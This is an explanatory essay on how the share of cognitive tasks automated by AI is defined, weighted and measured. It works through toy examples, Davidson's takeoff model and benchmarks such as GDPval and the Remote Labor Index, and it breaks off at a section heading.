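# What "percent of cognitive tasks automated" means: how the share is defined, weighted and used in AI takeoff models

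## The parts of an automation percentage

An automation percentage is an estimate of the share of some body of work that machines can do, or already do, in place of people. In writing on artificial intelligence, it usually takes the form "AI can automate x% of cognitive tasks". Cognitive tasks are the parts of work that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so the term covers nearly all office work and the thinking in manual jobs, such as when a plumber works out where a leak comes from. Economists use these figures to study wages and employment. Forecasters use them in takeoff models, which are models of how quickly AI will go from automating some cognitive work to automating all of it, given that AI also speeds up further work on AI.

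### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a unit of work with its own output: drafting a contract, entering a batch of invoices, answering a complaint. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, use the smartphone to explain how economists think of production as a set of tasks. Before a phone reaches a customer, someone or something has to design it, make the chip, battery and screen, assemble and check the parts, manage the stock, and advertise and ship the phone. For each task, a firm chooses some type of worker, machines, or a mixture. In this framework, automation means that equipment, software or algorithms take over a task that people did before. A better drill doesn't count as automation because the worker still does the drilling, only more productively.

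The International Labour Organization defines a job as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs, or should perform, for an employer or in self-employment, according to Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. An occupation is a group of similar jobs. The *Occupation* page of ESCO, the European Commission's classification of occupations, gives the example of managing the development of the ventilation system for one particular aircraft, a job that could belong to the occupation "project manager".

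Economists count tasks because a new technology rarely takes over a whole job at once. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, credit a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane with popularizing the approach. That paper's main finding was that American work moved away from routine tasks between 1960 and 1998, overwhelmingly within occupations. Job titles and the shares of workers who held them stayed fairly steady, so counting only occupations would have missed most of the change.

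Counting tasks requires a list, and almost all the empirical work takes its list from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries in the current release, 31.0. Each entry belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar work in two occupations appears twice. Most entries are labeled "core" or "supplemental". A task is core if at least 67% of respondents find it relevant to the occupation and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. Workers and occupational experts supply the ratings, and O*NET's *What's New?* lists new importance, relevance and frequency ratings for 205 occupations in the August 2026 release. The ratings don't cover how long a task takes, so anyone who wants hours per task has to estimate them.

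The wage bill is all the money that people earn from their work. A task's share of it is the time people spend on the task, multiplied by their hourly pay and divided by the total wage bill. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the United States had 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025, at an average of $69,770 a year. Their wage bill was about $10.8 trillion, excluding the self-employed, overtime and what employers spend on benefits. An occupation with fewer workers can have a larger share of the wage bill. The country had 754,500 lawyers and 2.6 million customer service representatives, but the lawyers earned more in total, about $140 billion compared with $121 billion.

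### Why takeoff models need one number

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) models takeoff as a feedback loop. Developers train AI with more effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted upward for better algorithms. The resulting AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks, including tasks in software research and chip design. Research then speeds up, GDP grows, companies spend more on training, and the next AI is trained with even more effective compute.

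In this loop, the share of tasks is an output of the part of the model that describes the effects of training, and an input to the equations for research progress and GDP. A list of eighteen thousand separate abilities would be no use in either place, so the model has to reduce AI's reach across the economy to one figure. Davidson also uses that figure to measure the length of takeoff, as the time from 20% to 100%, and gets a median of about three years.

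The percentage can also be converted into money. World GDP was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it went to labour, so AI that could automate 20% of the work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson also worked backwards from the value of the AI market, which people at the time put at $10–100 billion. Since 1% of the work comes to about $0.5 trillion, this suggested that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

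Both calculations work only if the percentage is a share of what labour earns, and Davidson does weight tasks by their economic value in 2020. A fifth of the tasks on a list, or a fifth of all working hours, might account for much more or less than a fifth of pay.

### The formula and a five-task economy

Take a list of tasks and number them. Give task i a weight, w_i, and a score, a_i, which is 1 if AI automates the task, 0 if it doesn't, and something in between if AI automates it in part. The automation share is then

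S = sum(w_i × a_i) / sum(w_i)

or in words, the weight of the automated work divided by the weight of all the work. Anyone who computes S has to make four choices: which tasks go on the list, what the weights measure, what AI must do for a task to score 1, and which year supplies the list and the weights (the base year). A reader who sees only the final percentage cannot recover any of the four.

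An economy with five tasks is small enough to work through by hand.

| Task | Hours | Hourly pay | Wages | Does AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 30 | $20 | $600 | Yes |
| Customer correspondence | 30 | $20 | $600 | Yes |
| Software | 20 | $60 | $1,200 | No |
| Legal analysis | 10 | $80 | $800 | No |
| Negotiation | 10 | $80 | $800 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $4,000 | |

The pay rates are invented but fairly close to American averages, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at $22.40 an hour for customer service representatives, $71.20 for software developers and $89.35 for lawyers.

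If every task has a weight of 1, AI has automated two tasks out of five, or 40%. If the weights are hours, it has automated 60 hours out of 100, or 60%. If the weights are wages, it has automated $1,200 worth of work out of $4,000, or 30%. The highest figure is twice the lowest, even though AI can do the same tasks in each case, because the two automated tasks take up a lot of time but pay little per hour. If AI had automated legal analysis and negotiation instead, the share would still be 40% by count, but it would be 20% by hours and 40% by wages.

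A consultant who mixed up the three and applied the 60% to the $4,000 wage bill would promise savings of $2,400 on work that costs employers $1,200.

Gaps this wide also appear in data on real occupations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied exposure scores, which rate how far AI could help with a task or speed it up. Exposure is a weaker notion than automation, but the weights work the same way. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed when supplemental tasks count half as much as core ones. The exposed tasks, such as keeping treatment records and referring clients elsewhere, fill only an estimated 16% of working time. For actuaries, 37% of tasks are exposed, but they fill an estimated 89% of working time, because actuaries spend most of their day on a few exposed tasks such as analysing statistics and calculating premiums. The time estimates combine O*NET's frequency ratings with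 a language model's judgements about which of two tasks takes longer, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though a fair amount of error would probably not eliminate a gap of fifty points.

Changing the list of tasks also changes the percentage. Suppose the five-task economy also includes 20 hours of packing parcels at $20 an hour. Adding this physical work to the list lowers the wage-weighted share from 30% to 27%, even though AI does the same work as before.

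The score also depends on the test used to assign it. If AI drafts all the customer correspondence but a clerk still spends half the old hours checking it, one analyst might score the task at 0.5, which gives 22.5% by wages. A stricter analyst, who gives no credit while a person is still involved, would score it at 0, which gives 15%. Analysts can also add conditions that have little to do with skill. Davidson, for instance, asks whether the switch would be profitable and whether there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

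The measure needs a fixed base year because automation changes the wages used as weights. Once employers stop paying people for data entry and correspondence, the wage bill drops to $2,800 (if nothing else changes), and all of it goes to tasks that AI doesn't do. An analyst who took the weights from that later year would find that AI had automated 0% of the economy, instead of the 30% given by the earlier weights.

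Lists of tasks also go out of date. O*NET's *Task Statements* had 19,695 entries in release 24.1, about 850 more than in the current release. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, but still uses 2020 as the base year. Accounts of his model also differ slightly. A forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, weights tasks by their economic value in 2022, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* weights them by their share of output in 2020. The two-year gap probably changes the weights little, but whether "economic value" means wages or output could make more difference.

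### Tasks, jobs and displaced workers

A figure of 30% is easy to misread even when an author has spelled out all four choices. "AI can automate 30% of tasks", "AI can do 30% of jobs" and "AI will displace 30% of workers" are different claims, and none implies another.

Suppose ten people each work ten of the five-task economy's 100 hours, and the pay for each task stays as it was. If everyone specialises, three people enter data, three write to customers, two write software, one does legal analysis and one negotiates. AI can then do everything in six of the ten jobs. If everyone instead does all five tasks, each person spends three hours on data entry, three on correspondence, two on software, and one each on legal analysis and negotiation. AI can then do 60% of the hours in every job, but it can't do all of any job. The share of jobs that AI can do entirely is therefore 60% in the first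 case and zero in the second, while the automation share by wages is 30% in both.

How many people lose their jobs depends on what employers and customers do next. In the version where everyone does everything, 40 hours of human work are left. The employer could dismiss six people and keep four on full hours, or keep all ten and cut them to four hours each. If cheaper service brought in two and a half times as much business, the remaining human tasks would fill 100 hours again, and the employer could keep all ten people on full hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly warn about their own results that an occupation in which AI could help with most of the working time may not lose jobs or pay, and that AI may not be able to automate all of it.

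Even attentive readers often confuse tasks with jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the 2023 report, describes the starting point of takeoff as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, but Davidson's 20% refers to tasks. In the version of the five-task economy where every worker does some of each task, AI can do well over 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, but can't do any job in full.

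## The definition in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) still has the most explicit definition of an automation share in the writing on takeoff, though its forecast is already out of date. Davidson expected AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), in about 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

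The full text, Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, also considers measuring takeoff by economic growth, for instance as the time GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. GDP is easy to measure, but it can stay low while AI improves enormously. In his growth model, if equipment and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. GDP may also respond long after dangerous capabilities have arrived. Davidson wanted a measure of what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work, so he chose the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Most of the words in that definition have a special meaning.

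### What counts as cognitive

Davidson counts any work that the human brain does as cognitive, which includes much of a plumber's job: taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what to do next. In a footnote to the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, he excludes only the "pure physical labour" that requires a body.

This makes manual jobs hard to weight. Suppose a plumber earns $40 in an hour spent looking, deciding and turning a wrench. These often happen at the same time, so timing them can't show how much of the $40 is for cognitive work, and the definition gives no other way to divide it. Manual jobs make up a much larger part of the measure if the whole $40 counts as cognitive than if only $10 does.

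AI could also automate all of the plumber's cognitive work and still need a person or a robot to do the physical work. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer points out that Davidson handles a possible shortage of robots only indirectly, by increasing the share of production that depends on capital. The reviewer wanted him to mention this far earlier in the report.

### Dollars earned and the effect on GDP

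The *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by its share of the wage bill. In an appendix, Davidson gives a definition he regards as more precise, the elasticity of GDP to the task. This is the percentage by which GDP would rise if the economy did 1% more of the task.

The two definitions often give the same weight. In the five-task economy, data entry takes 30 hours and earns $600 of the $4,000 in wages, so its weight is 15%. One percent more data entry is 0.3 hours. If an extra hour adds as much to output as it costs in pay, $20, then 0.3 hours adds $6. If output is also worth $4,000, a 1% increase in data entry raises it by 0.15%, which again gives a weight of 15%.

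The calculation depends on an extra hour of work adding exactly what it costs, which is why Davidson's condition is that the economy allocates its inputs efficiently. If an hour of software work cost $60 and added $100, while an hour of data entry cost $20 and added $10, employers could gain by buying more software work and less data entry. In an efficient economy, they have already made every such change. In a less efficient one, the two definitions give different weights. If an extra hour of data entry adds only $10, its weight is 7.5% by elasticity but still 15% by wages.

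Capital complicates the comparison slightly. Davidson assumes that 1% more of every task, including the tasks machines do, would raise GDP by 1%, so the elasticities of all tasks add up to 1. A task done by a machine is weighted by the cost of renting the machine. If labour receives half of GDP, a task that accounts for 1% of all wages has an elasticity of about 0.5%. The same halving applies to every task that people do, so it doesn't change a task's share of human work. This probably explains why the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* can weight tasks by output while Davidson weights them by earnings. In an efficient economy, both methods should give the same percentage.

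Davidson chose 2020 as the base year for convenience. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests rerunning the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to test directly how much the choice of year affects the forecast, though the reviewer wasn't very enthusiastic about the idea. Translation, for example, may have a low value in recent data only because machines have made it cheap.

The model weights research tasks separately. A research task's weight is the percentage by which research output would rise if researchers did 1% more of it. The same AI can therefore have different automation shares in the general economy and in software and hardware research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects the share for AI research to be higher at first, partly because there is a lot of code to train on and the work rarely involves handling physical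 objects.

### The smallest subtasks

Ordinary tasks, such as proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof or giving medical advice, have subtasks, which may have subtasks of their own. The percentages in the *Takeoff speeds report* refer to the lowest level of subtasks. Davidson therefore doesn't have to deal with AI that does part of a task, and every score in the formula for the automation share is either 0 or 1.

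He illustrates the measure with a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. The area of land represents the value of tasks in 2020, so AI that can perform 20% of tasks has covered a fifth of the map. The picture also helps explain why Davidson wants such small tasks. AI might be able to do only part of a large task, but a small enough task is like a single point on the map, which is either flooded or dry. Nobody has a list of tasks that small. O*NET's task statements are much coarser, and it isn't obvious where the division into subtasks should stop.

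### "Readily"

Davidson says AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows to use AI for it, and could do both within a year if they made it a priority.

Suppose an AI system can assess insurance claims well, but an insurer keeps its claims on paper in forty offices and would need three years to digitise them. AI can't readily do the task at that insurer. A later system that needs less preparation might pass the test even if it assesses claims no better, so the score reflects both how skilled AI is and how well it fits into existing workplaces. Astral Codex Ten explains "can automate" as being theoretically smart enough to automate, which leaves out both the profit requirement and the one-year limit. The same AI would get a higher percentage under that looser test.

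Both conditions are hypothetical. Davidson is measuring what AI could do if organisations chose to adopt it, so the percentage wouldn't change even if no company used a system.

The profit condition concerns the cost of switching. Davidson mostly sets aside the cost of running the AI, based on a rough calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report*. At the time, an A100, a common AI chip, rented for about $1 an hour and performed about 10^14 calculations a second. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so ten chips, at $10 an hour, would match it. He expected prices to keep falling, so that AI would soon be cheaper than a person at any task it could do. But $10 an hour is more than many of the world's workers earn, and Davidson admits that heavy demand for chips could push prices up again. The first AI that can do a task may also be very expensive to run. In that case, he says, it would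 be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable.

The one-year limit also affects the effective compute gap, which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Companies often need many years to reorganise a job so that a machine can do part of it. Under the one-year limit, AI may not count as automating much of a job until it can do nearly all of it, which brings the 20% mark closer to the 100% mark. Davidson counts this as a reason to expect a smaller gap. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that a smaller gap may be a poor substitute for modelling the delays, because although both shorten takeoff, events along the way could unfold completely differently.

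### Performing a task and automating it

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI that can readily *perform* x% of cognitive tasks from AI that could readily *automate* x%. Automating them also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. For example, an AI system that could perform half of all cognitive tasks couldn't replace half of the world's cognitive labour if there were only enough computing power to run one copy.

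In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion similarly productive ones. The exact threshold in his results is the point at which it becomes profitable for all the human writers to move to tasks that AI can't yet do, so it depends on his model, as he acknowledges. The threshold can also move, even though the weights stay at their 2020 values. If automating email leads more people to write code, it takes more copies of the AI to replace everyone who writes code.

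Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks, so one copy is enough. His main milestone of 100% requires enough copies to automate those tasks. The difference usually changes his results by less than a year, because an economy with enough computing power to train AGI can also run many copies. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, it could run about 10 trillion by the time someone trains the first AGI. If training AGI takes much less computing power than he assumes, the economy could run fewer copies at that point, and the distinction would matter more.

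### What the percentages are worth

Davidson converts 20% of cognitive tasks into $10 trillion a year by taking 20% of all pay, even though part of that pay is for physical effort. If thinking accounted for 70% of pay, 20% of cognitive work would come to $7 trillion. In the footnotes on Open Philanthropy's site, Davidson concedes that $10 trillion is a bit high for this reason. He also gives reasons why it could be too low. AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper to run, and it would speed up investment and technological progress. He doesn't quantify these effects, so it is hard to know whether they cancel out.

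The $10 trillion also depends on what happens to the workers. If they move to other tasks and are about as productive there, the economy gains their new output on top of what AI produces. If they stay idle, GDP may hardly change, and the money that used to pay their wages goes to the AI's owners. Davidson assumes workers move without delay, and lists this assumption among his model's limitations.

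The $10 trillion is also not a forecast of AI companies' revenue, because automated tasks tend to become cheap, so their share of spending falls even as total GDP rises. Davidson argues from the size of the AI market that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks in 2023. The falling share of spending weakens this argument, though even the highest estimate of the market was only a fifth of what 1% of tasks would be worth.

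### Why takeoff starts at 20%

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving. At 50%, AI might already be transforming the economy, so measuring from that point would miss much of the takeoff. By the same conversion, 5% would be worth $2.5 trillion a year and 50% would be worth $25 trillion.

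Automating even 20% of cognitive tasks may not mean that AI is close to automating all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that did not bring them close to automating the rest. AI could likewise pass 20% over several decades through fairly simple methods, and this might feel like ordinary progress.

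### The weaknesses Davidson concedes

Davidson says in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the share can't be measured straightforwardly. He trusts his forecasts of AI's capabilities more than his forecasts of its economic effects, but warns that measures of capability could be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality".

The appendix, "Value-weighted cognitive tasks", answers five objections, including that nobody could carry out the measurement. Davidson replies that, in principle, researchers could go through every task people do, work out what people earn from it, and ask whether AI could take it over with limited reorganisation. The researchers would have to make many arbitrary judgements, but could still reach rough conclusions. If that fails, he suggests that a sceptic could treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale running from today's AI to AGI.

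That last reply concedes too much. On an arbitrary scale, 20% wouldn't be worth $10 trillion or any other amount, and it couldn't serve as a share of tasks in Davidson's equations for GDP and research. For the model to work, the percentage must correspond, at least roughly, to work that people are paid to do.

Another objection is that people have already automated over 70% of the tasks of 1700 without explosive growth, so there is no clear reason to expect AI to be different. Davidson answers that the speed of automation matters, and that AI might eventually automate everything. Automating 90% of tasks might raise output per person tenfold, which would mean growth of about 0.8% a year if spread over 300 years, or about 26% a year if it happened over ten.

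Davidson finds it harder to dismiss two other objections, that new tasks will appear that AI can't do and that AI will make entirely new ways of working possible. He proposes to represent both with tasks already in his model, treating a new human task as a new use of a task that AI hasn't automated, and a new AI workflow as extra output from a task that it has. Modellers who expect many new human tasks should lower a parameter called ρ (rho), which controls how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. Those who expect many new AI workflows should raise it. Both could easily happen together, and ρ would then need adjusting in opposite directions at once. Davidson likes both workarounds, but he admits that the prospect of new tasks makes the percentage less useful and meaningful to him.

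The remaining objection is that automating one task can make related tasks easier to automate, because the work around them becomes more standardised. If the insurer digitises its claims for one purpose, AI may be able to take over several related tasks within a year. Davidson agrees, but leaves the effect out because it would greatly complicate the model. He thinks including it would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs somewhat less likely, and that his other uncertainties are much larger.

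Later modellers haven't adopted Davidson's definition as a standard. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model that links investment in AI to automation and growth, uses a share of all labour tasks and doesn't separate manual from cognitive ones. It also keeps its list of tasks fixed, though its developers acknowledge that new tasks could appear. AI Futures Project instead forecasts when AI could replace the entire coding staff of a project that is trying to build AGI. That milestone is easier to check because it concerns one kind of work in one organisation, but it can't replace the economy-wide share in an equation for GDP.

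## How finely work is divided into tasks

Davidson's percentages refer to the smallest subtasks of cognitive work, but nobody has a list of those. Researchers who want to measure the share automated have to use larger units, and the size they choose can change the result a great deal. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on a test of single documents and other deliverables, but succeeded 6.3% of the time on a test of whole freelance projects. The projects are about four times as long as the deliverables, though length explains less of the gap than one might expect.

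### Occupations, activities and clusters

Occupations are the largest unit in common use. O*NET's task statements are much smaller, and each is specific to one occupation. O*NET also lists broader work activities, such as "Edit written materials or documents", that several occupations can share.

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped the task statements into 38 clusters, averaging about 500 statements each. They had a language model estimate how each occupation divides its time among the clusters. Only 2% of occupations spend more than half their time on a single cluster, so nearly every job is a mixture even when the units are this coarse.

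Freund and Mann then use an economic model to work out what would happen if AI took over one cluster completely. They chose processing and analysing records, which they consider the cluster language models are most likely to automate (McKay, 2026, *How much of your job will AI take over?*). Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on records, 40% with customers and 20% on scheduling. In the model, a worker has to do everything the job still involves, so once AI handles the records, the clerk's other work expands in proportion, to 67% of the week with customers and 33% on scheduling.

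Clerks who were much better with records than with customers tend to leave for other occupations and earn less, while those who are good with customers stay and earn more. The biggest gains go to people who had avoided clerical work because they were bad at records and now move into it. Average pay in the affected occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the jobs. These results are projections from a model that holds the price of each occupation's output fixed and infers people's skills from the job histories of a single generation of Americans.

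The percentage automated depends heavily on how finely work is divided. If AI automates the records cluster, one of 38, the share is 2.6% by count. If the units are whole occupations, the share is close to zero, since hardly any occupation consists only of records work. Yet in the model many people change jobs, and some lose a lot of pay.

### Splitting one task into four

In the five-task economy, AI does data entry and customer correspondence but not software, which takes 20 hours and costs $1,200. Suppose an analyst splits software into four subtasks of 5 hours and $300 each: planning a program, writing it, testing it, and fixing the faults users report. AI can write and test programs, but it can't plan them or fix the reported faults.

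AI now does four tasks out of eight, so the share by count rises from 40% to 50%. By wages, AI does $1,800 worth of work out of $4,000, so that share rises from 30% to 45%. AI is exactly as capable as it was before. The analyst has made two changes at once, and they have different effects:

| | Share by count | Share by wages |
|---|---|---|
| Original five tasks | 2 of 5 = 40% | $1,200 of $4,000 = 30% |
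| Software split, all four subtasks still scored "no" | 2 of 8 = 25% | $1,200 of $4,000 = 30% |
| AI judged separately on each subtask | 4 of 8 = 50% | $1,800 of $4,000 = 45% |

Splitting software into four entries is enough to change the count, but it doesn't change the wage share, because the four entries still cost $1,200 between them. If the analyst had split data entry into four instead, AI would do five of the eight tasks, or 62.5%, and the wage share would still be 30%. A count therefore gives more weight to work that the list describes in more detail, and O*NET may not describe every occupation in equal detail.

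Wage weights solve that problem, but they don't prevent the rise from 30% to 45%. That rise comes from judging AI on smaller pieces of work, so it appears under any sensible weights. Scoring software as 0.5 without dividing it would also produce 45%. If AI counts as doing a task only when it can do every part of it, a finer list can raise the wage share or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

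Merging tasks has the opposite effect. If the analyst combines correspondence and negotiation into one task called client relations, the letters AI writes no longer count as automated work, and the wage share falls from 30% to 15%. The share is zero if the analyst treats the whole economy as one task.

### Why long projects fail more often

Larger units also give AI more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a project has ten steps, AI gets each one right 90% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If AI improves to 99% on each step, that chance rises to about 90%. So a percentage based on projects can stay low for a long time and then climb steeply, while one based on steps moves only a few points.

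Even very reliable models fail more often when steps are chained. In an example from the analyst firm Signal65, a model that succeeds at 98.6% of single jobs completes only about 90% of IT workflows that chain five steps. Five steps at 98.6% each would give 93%, and the rest of the loss comes from additional steps where the model has to retrieve information.

Assuming that steps fail independently is a strong assumption, though. With the same 90% success rate on each of ten steps, AI could complete anywhere from none of the projects, if each had exactly one failed step, to 90% of them, if all the failures happened in the same few projects. AI may also notice a mistake and repair it in a later step, as people do.

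### Single deliverables and whole projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of single deliverables, such as a price quote in a spreadsheet or a report on an insurance claim. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay. A language model labeled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the American wage bill.

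The 60% rule is itself an all-or-nothing judgement about a large unit. An occupation at 59% drops out along with all its digital work.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. To score AI, other experts in the occupation compare its work with a professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time.

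The usual GDPval score is the percentage of wins and ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in the original paper, 47.6%. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). That is still the latest official figure, as OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, doesn't include a GDPval result. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, has tested newer models on its own version of GDPval, but it rates them against each other, and those ratings can't be converted into a percentage of human work.

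*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects instead. Most come from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, who supplied the brief, the input files and their own finished work. The researchers used Upwork's categories because O*NET's fit freelance work less well. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but half took 11.5 hours or less. AI succeeds if human evaluators judge that its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

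The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3% of projects, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and its Fable 5 on 15.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since, so current models would probably do better.

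| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One deliverable | One whole project |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Origin | Experts wrote tasks based on their work | Mostly real projects that freelancers had completed |
| Typical work | Research, writing, spreadsheets | Design, 3D models, video, architecture |
| Test | Experts prefer AI's work or call it a tie | As good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client |
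| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best official score | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

A project in the Remote Labor Index often contains several deliverables. One client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An AI that drew a perfect floor plan but made poor pictures would get no credit for the project, but it would get credit for the plan if each deliverable were scored separately.

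But this can't be the whole explanation. The average project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. If GPT-5.5 had an 84.9% chance of success on each of four independent tasks, it would complete 0.849^4, or about 52%, of the projects. A 6.3% completion rate would require about 17 such tasks in a row. The Center for AI Safety also found that AI's success rate on these projects doesn't fall as the human hours increase, and may even rise slightly. The models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled person, but can finish in minutes some coding or digital art projects that take people much longer. Hours are an imperfect guide to the number of steps, so mistakes may still accumulate in some projects, but length clearly doesn't separate the easy projects from the hard ones.

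The kind of work probably matters more. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that evaluators must be able to judge a project's output by looking at it or listening to it, which tilts the Remote Labor Index towards multimedia. AI is generally weaker at multimedia than at text. Scores also depend on who evaluates the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.3% to 17.9%, partly because catching a fake 3D rendering requires opening and inspecting the model file.

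Some failures depend on the size of the unit. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts the failed projects of earlier AI systems into overlapping groups. About 46% were of poor quality, which would also make a single picture fail. But 36% were incomplete, and 15% were inconsistent, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next, though each view might have passed by itself. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the unit would require splitting the same projects into deliverables and scoring the same AI output both as whole projects and as separate deliverables.

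### The work between tasks

Both tests give AI all the information it needs at the start. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, which file is current, or whether the task is worth doing. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the models did worse with less context. Their test also leaves out tasks that require communication between people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service.

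Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* mentions other omissions, including meetings and gradually earning a client's trust. Such work takes up paid time but often has no separate output, so it is easy to leave off a list of tasks. This is one reason Brand and Burnham don't expect even very high scores to mean that AI has automated whole professions. They expect people to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking.

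Dividing work more finely makes the problem worse, because each new boundary may require someone to hand work over. Suppose that 2 of the 20 software hours are spent explaining the plan to whoever writes the program and passing test results back. An analyst who divides all 20 hours among the four subtasks gives AI credit for half of this coordination. If a person still has to do all the coordination, the subtasks take only 4.5 hours each. AI then does $540 worth of software work instead of $600, and its wage share is 43.5% instead of 45%. This error is small, but it could be much larger with forty subtasks.

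### Sorting chats into tasks

Unit size causes a different problem for researchers who classify chatbot conversations by task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares classified chats from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with a national survey of American workers. Respondents saw the ten most important O*NET work activities for their occupation and reported which they regularly did and which they used AI for.

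In the OpenAI data, more than 15% of chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", yet only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit do it as part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document or writing up research. Software that classifies chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it tends to assign a generic label. In the chat data, the ten most common activities account for 46% to 61% of AI use, compared with 22% in the survey.

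Misclassification may not explain the entire difference, because chat data count conversations while the survey counts workers, and a person who edits all day might start many conversations. Misclassification still matters once an analyst attaches wages to the labels. If a lawyer in the five-task economy gets an hour's help with the wording of a contract, and the software classifies it as customer correspondence, the analyst will value that hour at $20 instead of $80.

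Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats into basic activities, such as writing, instead of detailed O*NET tasks. With those broader categories, writing is the most common use in both the OpenAI data and earlier rounds of the survey. A more detailed list is better only if the data contain enough information to choose between its entries.

### Is there a smallest task?

Davidson's approach seems to require a fine division, since he wants tasks so small that AI can either do them or not. But work can be divided too finely. If a programmer's work were divided into keystrokes, computers would have scored 100% decades ago, because a machine can produce any keystroke. The list would leave out the difficult part of the job, which is choosing which keys to press and in what order.

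The automation share doesn't necessarily approach a true value as work is divided into smaller tasks. It can only if each smaller task keeps its portion of the judgement and coordination that the larger task required, and at some point that becomes impossible.

One alternative is to define a task as the smallest piece of work that one person could hand to another and then check. This keeps the judgement inside the task, but the division depends on how people organise their work. A translation agency might have separate people translate, edit and proofread, while a translator working alone does all three without handing anything over. Another option is to treat whatever customers buy as one item as a single task, but what they buy together also changes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported that clients were combining tasks in new ways.

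There is probably no natural smallest task, but some divisions suit a takeoff model better than others. Davidson assumes that when AI takes over a task, people move to the tasks it can't yet do. This requires employers to be able to separate the tasks AI does from the ones people do. If AI can write a program but the person planning it must also write it to plan it properly, a list that counts planning and writing as separate tasks will overstate how much work AI can take over.

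## Counting tasks or weighting them by time, wages or output

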